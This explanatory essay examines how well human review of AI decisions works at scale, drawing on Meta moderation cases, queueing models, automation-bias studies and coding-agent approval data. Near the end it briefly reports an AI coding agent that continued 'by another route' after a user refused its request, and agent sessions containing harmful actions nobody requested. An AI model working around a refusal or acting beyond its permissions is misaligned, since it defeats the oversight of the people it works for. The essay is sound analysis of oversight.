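# The limits of human review when AI decisions arrive at machine volume

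## What does it mean for a person to review an AI decision?

Human review of AI decisions is a safeguard in which a person examines an automated system's decision and can change it, before or after it takes effect. Social media companies use such systems to remove posts, banks to score borrowers, and public agencies to assess benefit claims or estimate the risk of domestic violence. Many of these organisations promise that a person will check the result, and some laws require it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Oversight is broader than review, since it also includes watching a system as it runs and stepping in when something goes wrong.

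A promise of human review can mean that an official must approve a decision before it takes effect, that a moderator reads a complaint afterwards, or that an auditor checks a batch of old files. One Facebook comment from Colombia went through nearly all of these kinds of review.

### A cartoon in Colombia

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon under someone else's post. It imitated the crest of the national police, showing three officers kicking and clubbing a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). Sixteen months later Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the cartoon, although it broke no rule. These details come from *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content moderation.

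Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules. Software converts each image into a string of data, called a hash, and uses it to look for the same image elsewhere on the platform. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images related to criminal organisations. Hash matching is far simpler than a language model, but people could intervene at the same points as they could in any automated system.

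Reviewers could have stepped in before the decision took effect. Meta's procedure for this type of bank required two reviewers to agree before an image was added, so people did look at the cartoon, but only once, when deciding whether to add it. Nobody then looked at the individual comments that the software removed.

People at Meta could also have stepped in while the system ran. The company had alerts for banked images when users often won appeals against their removal. One of these alerts reached an engineering team at about the time the comment was removed, but nobody had acted on it a month later.

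When the user whose case reached the Oversight Board first appealed, Meta upheld the removal, but under a different rule, the one against incitement to violence. Of 215 users who appealed the removal of the same image, 210 won.

The last chance to catch the error was a later audit. Meta monitored individual banks for rising numbers of mistakes but did not measure how accurate the banks were for any given policy. The error came to light only when the Board chose this case, after which Meta restored the comment and every other copy it had wrongly removed. The Board provides outside review, but it picks cases for their importance, so its review is not a statistical audit. Such an audit, which closely examines a random sample of decisions, would have shown Meta how often its banks were wrong.

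### Why the stage matters

Researchers classify these openings in different ways. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) separates oversight at design time, run time and inspection time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes between a person who must act before any decision takes effect and one who stands outside the process and intervenes when necessary. Engineers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". A human on the loop need not review every decision, which is a great advantage when there are millions of them. But somebody has to notice which decisions need intervention, and Meta's unanswered alert is a fair example of how that can fail.

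The value of a correction also depends on when it comes. On October 17, 2026, Meta's automated protections wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, at the height of its national day of action. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not get back in for several hours more, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). The Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why the account was not in cross-check, a Meta program that can have a person review important civic accounts before a decision is made. In Brazil the same month, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, a limit that the 90-minute No Kings outage would have met.

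An appeal does not guarantee that a person will review the case either. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a user who reported an explicit AI-generated image of an Indian public figure. Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours, without review, and then automatically closed the user's appeal. By June 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures that Wallace cites, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. A check by a language model is not human review, whether or not it works well.

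### What makes review meaningful

Mistakes sometimes survive review by several people. In February 2026 a woman posted an Instagram video about the side effects of drugs she had taken for nausea in pregnancy, and mentioned that she had received fentanyl during labour. Software flagged the post, several people reviewed it, and Meta removed it under a rule against admitting to the use of high-risk drugs and put a strike on her account. She appealed, and another human reviewer upheld the removal. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta found that its policy allows people to mention their use of prescription drugs, provided that only adults can see the post and Instagram does not recommend it. The Oversight Board's *Pregnancy Prescription Drugs Case To Examine Awareness-Raising Content* and Meta's *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth* (2026) both describe this sequence, but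 neither explains how so many reviewers missed the exception.

On paper, this user had more human review than most people ever get. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its TechDispatch issue *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions", as opposed to a formality or a symbolic gesture. That definition explains what this user's review lacked. The opposite of meaningful oversight is nominal review, which exists on paper but could not, or in practice does not, change decisions.

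This is a demanding test. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that policy documents which call for "meaningful" human input do not define it precisely, though they agree that reviewers need the competence and authority to override the machine. An organisation can satisfy that with a job description. The EDPS asks for better decisions, and an organisation can only show those by measuring them. (Courts and regulators apply legal tests of their own, and the EDPS says that it is not offering a legal interpretation.)

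### Measuring what reviewers do

Five terms are necessary here. The examples assume that a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers read all 10,000 and change 300 decisions, of which 200 had been wrong and 100 had been right. Later, 50 claimants appeal and 30 win.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | The share of all decisions that are wrong by an agreed standard | The system gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong: 5% |
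| Catch rate | The share of the machine's wrong decisions that a reviewer detects and corrects | Reviewers correct 200 of the 500 errors: 40% |
| Override rate | The share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes, rightly or wrongly | Reviewers change 300 of 10,000 decisions: 3% |
| Reversal rate | The share of appealed decisions that change on appeal | 30 of 50 appeals succeed: 60% |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately | A reviewer approves a refusal without opening the file |

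After review, 400 decisions are wrong, because the reviewers missed 300 errors and introduced 100. Review has cut the error rate from 5% to 4%. That is an improvement, so it passes the EDPS's test, but it is much smaller than most people would expect if told that a person checks every claim.

An override rate has to be compared with the AI's error rate to show how well people review its decisions. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, so they overrode about 5%. Whether that is too low depends on how often VioGén is wrong. If it is wrong in 5% of cases and the officers changed exactly those, their review was perfect. If it is wrong in 20%, they let most of the errors through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026),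 which deals with AI systems that write and test software, therefore compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate.

The catch rate is more informative but harder to measure, because someone has to know which decisions were wrong. One solution is to plant errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes doing this in regular tests, and X-ray security screening already does it with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners whether they caught them. Planted errors can also reveal automation bias, which researchers have found even among experienced radiologists.

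Reversal rates need the most caution because they cover only the people who appealed. The 98% reversal rate for the Colombian cartoon shows that something was badly wrong with that entry in the bank. It can't be used to work out how many people lost the image without appealing, and Meta barred the Oversight Board from publishing the total number of removals. The rate also doesn't measure the accuracy of Meta's moderation as a whole. When the Board asked for assessments of how accurately Meta enforces its hate speech policy, the company said it would share accuracy data with the Board in confidence but not with the public.

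### The conditions for meaningful review

The EDPS bases its explanation of why reviewers miss what they are meant to catch largely on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to make a difference, know enough about the situation, have control over their own actions, and intend to do what the role is for. An overseer can lack self-control through no fault of their own, for example if watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

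The EDPS adopts these four conditions and also advises organisations on time, training, expertise and protection from reprisals. Together, the conditions and advice mean that a reviewer needs information, time, competence, authority and freedom from pressure to agree.

The EDPS's examples include failures of each. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In England in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual set up an external advisory group for its grading algorithm but gave the group no power to change how Ofqual applied it.

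Even when no manager forbids reviewers to disagree with an AI, subtler pressures can leave them with no wish to. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to claim back supposed overpayments, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued. In an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, the European Commission's research centre found that participants were no more inclined to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first.

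Meeting the five requirements does not guarantee effective review. The EDPS calls its conditions necessary, while Sterz and colleagues make the stronger claim, with "if and only if", that theirs are also sufficient. The EDPS's claim is safer, because a well-informed, unhurried expert can still misread a rule. The requirements are most useful for predicting where review will fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the overseer is able to act from whether intervention is feasible, given how often it is necessary and how much effort it takes. A person who meets every requirement when reviewing ten cases a day may meet hardly any of them when reviewing a thousand.

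### What review is for

Sterz and colleagues say the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and the EDPS follows them. That is reasonable for a definition, but people who demand human review usually want more from it. Human review has at least four aims: to correct the individual case, to find faults in the system, to let the affected person be heard, and to make someone answerable for the outcome.

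Reviewers can achieve the first of these aims without contributing to the second. Meta's appeal reviewers corrected 210 removals of the Colombian cartoon, one at a time, while the image stayed in the bank and the software kept removing it. The Board therefore recommended that Meta reassess a banked image when a high proportion of appeals against its removal succeed. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta reported early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeal results to trace the causes of wrongful removals.

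Auditing a sample of decisions can reveal that a system makes too many mistakes, or that its mistakes mostly harm one group. But as the EDPS points out, the harm may already have happened, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may have no redress at all.

Being heard is also different from getting the right result. The woman who posted about her pregnancy told the Board that she wanted to reduce the stigma around pain relief and had not encouraged anyone to take a particular drug. Better software could have correctly restored her video without anyone reading her explanation. Whether she would then have lost something of value is a separate question.

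A human signature can make answerability worse. The EDPS warns against using operators as scapegoats and cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the way the person nearest a failing system absorbs the blame. On Sterz and colleagues' account, responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control, so it is unjust to blame a reviewer who had ten seconds and half the file. It makes more sense to blame the organisation that set the time limit.

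Any replacement for human review has to face the same four aims, and it may serve one of them well while failing another.

### Three separate limits

Volume limits review when there are more decisions than the available reviewers can read with care. Speed limits review when a decision does harm before anyone can react, as the No Kings suspension did, even if it is the only decision that day. Opacity limits review when a reviewer with enough time and full authority still cannot tell whether the system's output is right. Hiring more reviewers eases the problem of volume but does little about speed or opacity.

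## At what volume can people no longer review every decision?

Whether people can review every decision depends on how many cases arrive, how long a proper review takes, and how much time the reviewers have. Together these give the team's utilisation, the share of its available time that the work requires:

utilisation = (cases per day × minutes per case) ÷ reviewer minutes per day

Suppose 20 reviewers each have 400 minutes a day for casework, and a proper review takes eight minutes. The team has 8,000 minutes a day, enough to review 1,000 cases. If 950 cases arrive in a day, reviewing them takes 7,600 minutes, so utilisation is 0.95.

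### How a queue grows

A queue can form even when the team has enough time on average. Cases arrive unevenly, some take longer than others, and reviewers cannot save an idle half-hour on Monday for a rush on Tuesday. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analyse teams that check AI output with a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = [u ÷ (1 − u)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × time per case

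u is utilisation, and c² measures how much review times vary. The model treats the whole team as one fast reviewer who, in this example, finishes a case every 0.4 minutes. In the simplest version, cases arrive at random and c² is 1, so the middle term is 1 and has no effect.

| Cases arriving per day | Utilisation | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.4 minutes |
| 900 | 0.9 | 3.6 minutes |
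| 950 | 0.95 | 7.6 minutes |
| 988 | 0.988 | 33 minutes |
| 999 | 0.999 | 400 minutes, a full working day |
| 1,050 | 1.05 | No limit: the backlog grows by 50 cases a day |

Going from 950 cases a day to 988 adds only 4% to the work but roughly quadruples the average wait. The waits are still short because 20 people share one queue. With a lone specialist at a utilisation of 0.988, each case would wait about 11 working hours. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore define capacity by the scarcest group, such as senior reviewers, rather than by the size of the whole staff.

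Above 1,000 cases a day, the average wait keeps growing. At 1,050 a day, 12,500 cases are waiting after a year of 250 working days, and a new case waits two and a half weeks. At 2,000 a day, a new case at that point waits a full year.

An AI system that drafts decisions for people to check may not shorten the queue, even if it saves time on the average case. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a person needs an hour on average to handle a case by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain errors that the reviewer misses, and these come back for rework that takes more than two hours. The average still falls to 51 minutes, but the occasional long case delays the cases behind it, so waits are longer with the AI unless the manual team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time.

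### The European Union's count of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a "statement of reasons" when restricting their content, and to file each statement in a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements for the previous 180 days, or about 21.1 million a day. Spending one minute on each would take about 44,000 eight-hour shifts every day, or about 62,000 people working five days a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

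One minute per decision is a tight allowance. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reports that the database omits the moderated content and that over 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms, not a law. A reviewer would have to find the post and work out which rule the platform had applied before judging whether the decision was right.

However, many of these decisions hardly need a person. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a developer's analysis of the Commission's data, found that Google Shopping files the large majority of statements, almost all of them about product listings it took down as out of scope. People also make some of the decisions themselves, and the Commission's figures put the fully automated share at 43%. Checking only the fully automated decisions would still take about 19,000 shifts a day at one minute per decision.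 But if 99% of them were routine listings that nobody needed to read, reviewers could spend eight minutes on each of the rest with about 1,500 shifts a day, a realistic number for an industry of this size.

Platforms file statements only when they restrict something, so the count also omits the many posts that software examined and left alone. Reviewing every decision would mean reviewing those too.

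The volume also varies over time. According to the European Commission's *Search "Statements of reasons"*, the six-month total was 10.7 billion in April 2025 but 2.4 billion by June 2026. Some of the volume reflects how platforms choose to moderate. Ranucci and colleagues cite Drolsbach and Pröllochs's finding that TikTok took nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X.

### Hiring more reviewers

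Hiring works best against a small, steady shortfall. In the example of 1,050 cases a day, one more reviewer would let the team keep up with new cases, and a second would let it reduce the backlog. But if the two recruits need six months of training, and two experienced colleagues spend half their time teaching them, capacity falls to 950 cases a day during the training. The backlog then grows by 100 cases a day and reaches 12,500 before the recruits start work. The enlarged team needs another year to clear it.

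At an assumed €30 an hour, a reviewer costs €240 a day and handles 50 cases, so review adds €4.80 to the cost of each decision. That is cheap for a disability claim but expensive for a product listing. Even at one minute per decision, reviewing everything in the EU database would cost more than €10 million a day.

These costs also reduce the savings that justified automation. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that an organisation with enough workers to review its decisions faithfully would not need automation, because those workers could make the decisions themselves. This goes too far, since checking an answer can be quicker than working it out. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, automation still saves nine minutes per case after checking and rework. The saving disappears only if reviewers miss errors in more than about 21% of drafts.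 Clyde's argument is strongest where a reviewer has to read the whole file to form an independent view, and those are often the cases where people most want human review.

Hiring also has a longer-term problem, described in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026). If the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of reviewers, the work will eventually exceed capacity, however much slack there was at the start. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling a team that otherwise stays the same size delays that point by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that growth continues, and the EU count fell by more than three-quarters in 14 months. Where volume is stable, hiring may be enough.

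### Four responses to overload

If more cases keep arriving than the team can handle, an organisation can let cases wait, spend less time on each, review only some, or admit fewer.

Letting cases wait protects the quality of each review but harms the people affected. The harm is greatest when the decision has already taken effect, because a wrongly removed post stays down and a wrongly refused claimant goes without money until the review. Agency backlogs and slow moderation appeals both cause this harm.

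Spending less time on each case is the least visible response. Cutting each review from eight minutes to seven minutes and 37 seconds would absorb the extra 50 cases a day. At 10,000 cases a day, the same approach leaves 48 seconds for each. Naito cites a study by Frakes and Wasserman of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours allocated to each application. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

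Busy reviewers may also start skipping cases without any instruction to do so. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of checking × cost of a missed error)

When the queue is long, every minute spent on one case delays all the others, so a draft needs a higher chance of error before it is worth checking. In one calculation, this threshold rose from about 11% to 33% when risky drafts became more common. A draft with a 25% chance of error would therefore be checked in the quieter period but not in the busier one. The figures come from parameters that Bartolucci and Vivo chose, not from observations of real reviewers, but even a conscientious reviewer with no automation bias would raise the threshold to keep the queue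 moving.

An organisation can instead decide openly to review only some cases and give each one the full eight minutes. It then needs a good way to choose those cases, and it has to accept that nobody will correct errors in the rest unless someone complains.

### Limiting what enters review

Naito favours admitting fewer cases, at least in fields such as patents and academic publishing, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month.

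Naito's design combines a limit of this kind, tied to each person's verified identity, with a cap on the total time reviewers spend, for example 100 hours a week. Since people might respond by making each submission longer, software also scores submissions by counting features such as claims, pages and references. In the simplest version, the software divides each count by the usual number and multiplies the results, so an application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 8 (2 × 2 × 2).

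Anyone who exceeds the score threshold or the personal limit has to wait. In Naito's illustration, the applicant waits at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, and waits again for every further submission. A submission at eight times the threshold would mean 16 hours of waiting. Naito uses the example only to show that an institution could ration review without judging content, and does not recommend it as it stands. Judging the content of submissions before accepting them would either use up the reviewers' time or leave the choice to an AI system that makes its own mistakes.

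The cap guarantees that reviewers are not overloaded, but applicants may still not get an answer. If demand keeps growing, either the backlog grows or the institution admits an ever smaller share of submissions. In Naito's simulation, the full design delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. If applicants learn to beat the score within about six years, the design does better in fewer than half of the runs. Even in the median run, half of all demand exceeds capacity by the tenth year, compared with 82% without the design. Naito assumed the ranges behind these results rather than estimating them from data. The simple limit on submissions is the most robust part of the design, because it slows growth and is harder to game than the score.

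The proposal works much less well where the reviewing body cannot refuse cases. Most people who claim a benefit file one claim, so a limit per person would remove very few. The score would single out the longest files, which may well belong to people with the most complicated illnesses. Naito would protect applicants by fixing the legal date of a submission when they file it. That preserves an inventor's priority over later applicants, but a benefit claimant would still go without the money while waiting for a decision.

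Naito accepts that a cap on court filings is similarly hard to justify, because litigants have a right of access to a court, and that urgent proceedings would need exemptions. European law also gives people a right to a hearing within a reasonable time. Courts already limit the length of briefs, and in California a person declared a vexatious litigant needs a judge's permission to file a new case without a lawyer. But deciding whether to give permission takes up the judge's time, which the limit is meant to save. Even patent offices may not be free to set limits. The United States Patent and Trademark Office adopted a cap on claims in 2007 and rescinded it in 2009 after a court challenge.

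An organisation whose own AI system produces the cases can reduce their number by letting the system decide less. Naito's earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), argues for using AI less in high-stakes fields as it becomes more capable. A platform could do this by switching off an unreliable filter and leaving more posts up. But a benefits agency that switches off its system still has to decide every claim, and a person usually takes longer to decide a claim than to check the system's decision. Unless the agency can hire more staff, it has to choose between longer waits, shorter reviews and decisions that nobody checks.

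## How many of a machine's errors do human reviewers catch?

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the 20,000 errors correct 12,000. But if they also wrongly overturn 1% of the 980,000 correct decisions, they add 9,800 errors, so review reduces the total by only 2,200. If they catch 30% of the errors, they correct 6,000 and still add 9,800, so review increases the total by 3,800.

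### When review does net harm

Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × error rate > wrongful override rate × (1 − error rate)

The wrongful override rate is the share of the machine's correct decisions that reviewers overturn. In the table, it stays at 1% while the other two rates vary.

| Machine's error rate | Catch rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions, before → after review |
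|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 15,000 | 9,500 | 50,000 → 44,500 |
| 2% | 60% | 12,000 | 9,800 | 20,000 → 17,800 |
| 2% | 30% | 6,000 | 9,800 | 20,000 → 23,800 |
| 1% | 60% | 6,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 → 13,900 |

As a machine becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. If reviewers overturn 1% of correct decisions, they add more errors than they remove once the machine's error rate falls below about 1%, even if they catch every error it makes.

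This count treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. With an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 30%, review is still worthwhile if leaving an error in place does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as overturning a correct decision. The ratio is far higher when a missed error deletes a company's database and overturning a correct decision wastes a minute of someone's time.

Reviewers may also overturn much more than 1% of correct decisions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If an organisation overturned every rating the experts disagreed with, review would reduce the total number of errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. The experts also did little in response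 to what they noticed, revising their own ratings in 21% of instances where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

### A heart-sound AI that gets worse

In a randomised trial published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what doctors do when a system they have reason to trust starts to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). They asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, then none. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording,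 as a further sign of malfunction.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation first. The others had to classify each sound unaided and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think before the machine's answer can anchor them.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there. In that block, the group that made their own judgments before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The unaided judgments of the group that judged first had stayed about as accurate as at the start, so tiredness does not explain the fall. They had more right answers before they saw the AI's recommendation than afterwards. They also lost confidence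 in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

In the first block, participants had the opposite problem and overturned too many correct recommendations. The AI was wrong in one case in ten, while participants using its help were wrong in nearly two. They must have overturned between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

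This was a laboratory task with no patient to examine, and the decline was much steeper than in most real malfunctions. All participants went through the blocks in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. Still, the participants had medical training and no deadline, and they could replay each recording as often as they liked.

### Accepting wrong advice

Giving up a correct answer because a machine disagrees is a clear case of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly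 when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists. Even the very experienced group misrated over half of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions, either by accepting the suggestion or by making a different mistake.

Text written by a language model is no easier to check. Biro and colleagues gave physicians AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors and noticed missing information about as often as false statements.

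Training physicians to use AI does not remove the bias either. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI-trained physicians were 14 percentage points less accurate when a language model gave a confident but wrong diagnosis. KAUST says the comparison group worked without AI, but according to the abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, that group received error-free AI advice. If the abstract is right, part of the gap may come from the lack of correct advice rather than from the wrong advice.

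### When errors are rare

Most of these experiments made errors far more common than they would be in a system worth deploying. They therefore probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in practice, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare (the low-prevalence effect). *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared 50% of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

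The best field evidence comes from a breast-screening service at an American hospital. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case as unusual. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

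The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, so the rarity of cancers in the clinic may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists had, if anything, more reason to try hard in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, found that when targets are rare, people remain about as able to tell them from everything else, but require more evidence before reporting one. Professionals raised their threshold about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated, though the direction is consistent.

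In these studies, people searched for tumours, weapons or letters on a screen, which is a different task from checking an AI's decisions. The closest evidence comes from people who label data for AI systems. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that they also missed more targets when targets were rarer. If AI review works the same way, a more accurate machine will leave fewer errors to catch, and reviewers will catch a smaller share of them. But reviewers who demand more evidence should also overturn fewer correct decisions. In Evans and colleagues' study, the false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could have been due to chance.

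### Long sessions and short deadlines

Declining vigilance is a related problem that mainly affects people who monitor a running system. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the classic vigilance experiments asked people to watch for signals that appeared briefly and then vanished. An operator whose attention drifts may miss such a signal entirely. A radiologist's image or a benefits file stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so the reviewer can, in principle, look again.

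Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners' work got worse when they had fewer hours per application, which is field evidence that time pressure harms review. The laboratory evidence is less clear. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between time limits and the low-prevalence effect, possibly because experiments with short limits also tend to use simpler images. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect. Reviewers need enough time to look properly, but some who have it will still miss errors they do not expect.

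### Approving requests all day

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, provide unusually large amounts of data on repeated approvals. An agent may stop dozens of times a day to ask permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate alone proves little. The number of users who choose not to be asked is more telling. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost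 anything on a computer.

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was about. Partway through each session, one ordinary request turned into a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so some of that drop may reflect differences between the testers, such as how fast they clicked.

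Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command could not harm anything of theirs, which may have made them less careful. But they knew they were being evaluated, which gave them a reason to concentrate that a developer working alone doesn't have.

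Data from real projects also suggest that human reviewers miss more harmful actions than an automated check does. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These data are harder to interpret because an AI model graded the harm and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

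Developers who review code carefully can still be careless about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss the harm from such actions, because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but few developers would have a reason to exaggerate their own negligence.

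*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that frequent approval of an agent's requests may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust in the agent. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit, and such an experience may make refusing seem pointless.

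### When people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence on whether human review helps comes from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* compares people working with an AI to people alone and to the AI alone. It measures differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, so that results from different tasks can be pooled. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

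People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to how organisations practise human review.

One of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows the pattern well because the AI was equally accurate in each task:

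| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People increased the AI's errors from 270 to 310 per 1,000 cases with hotel reviews, but reduced them from 270 to 100 with birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

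*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, an update restricted to generative AI, which again found that people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the close match with the 2024 result is more persuasive than the exact figure.

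The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits Cabrera's hotel-review study, where people would have done best not to intervene in the cases they were bad at.

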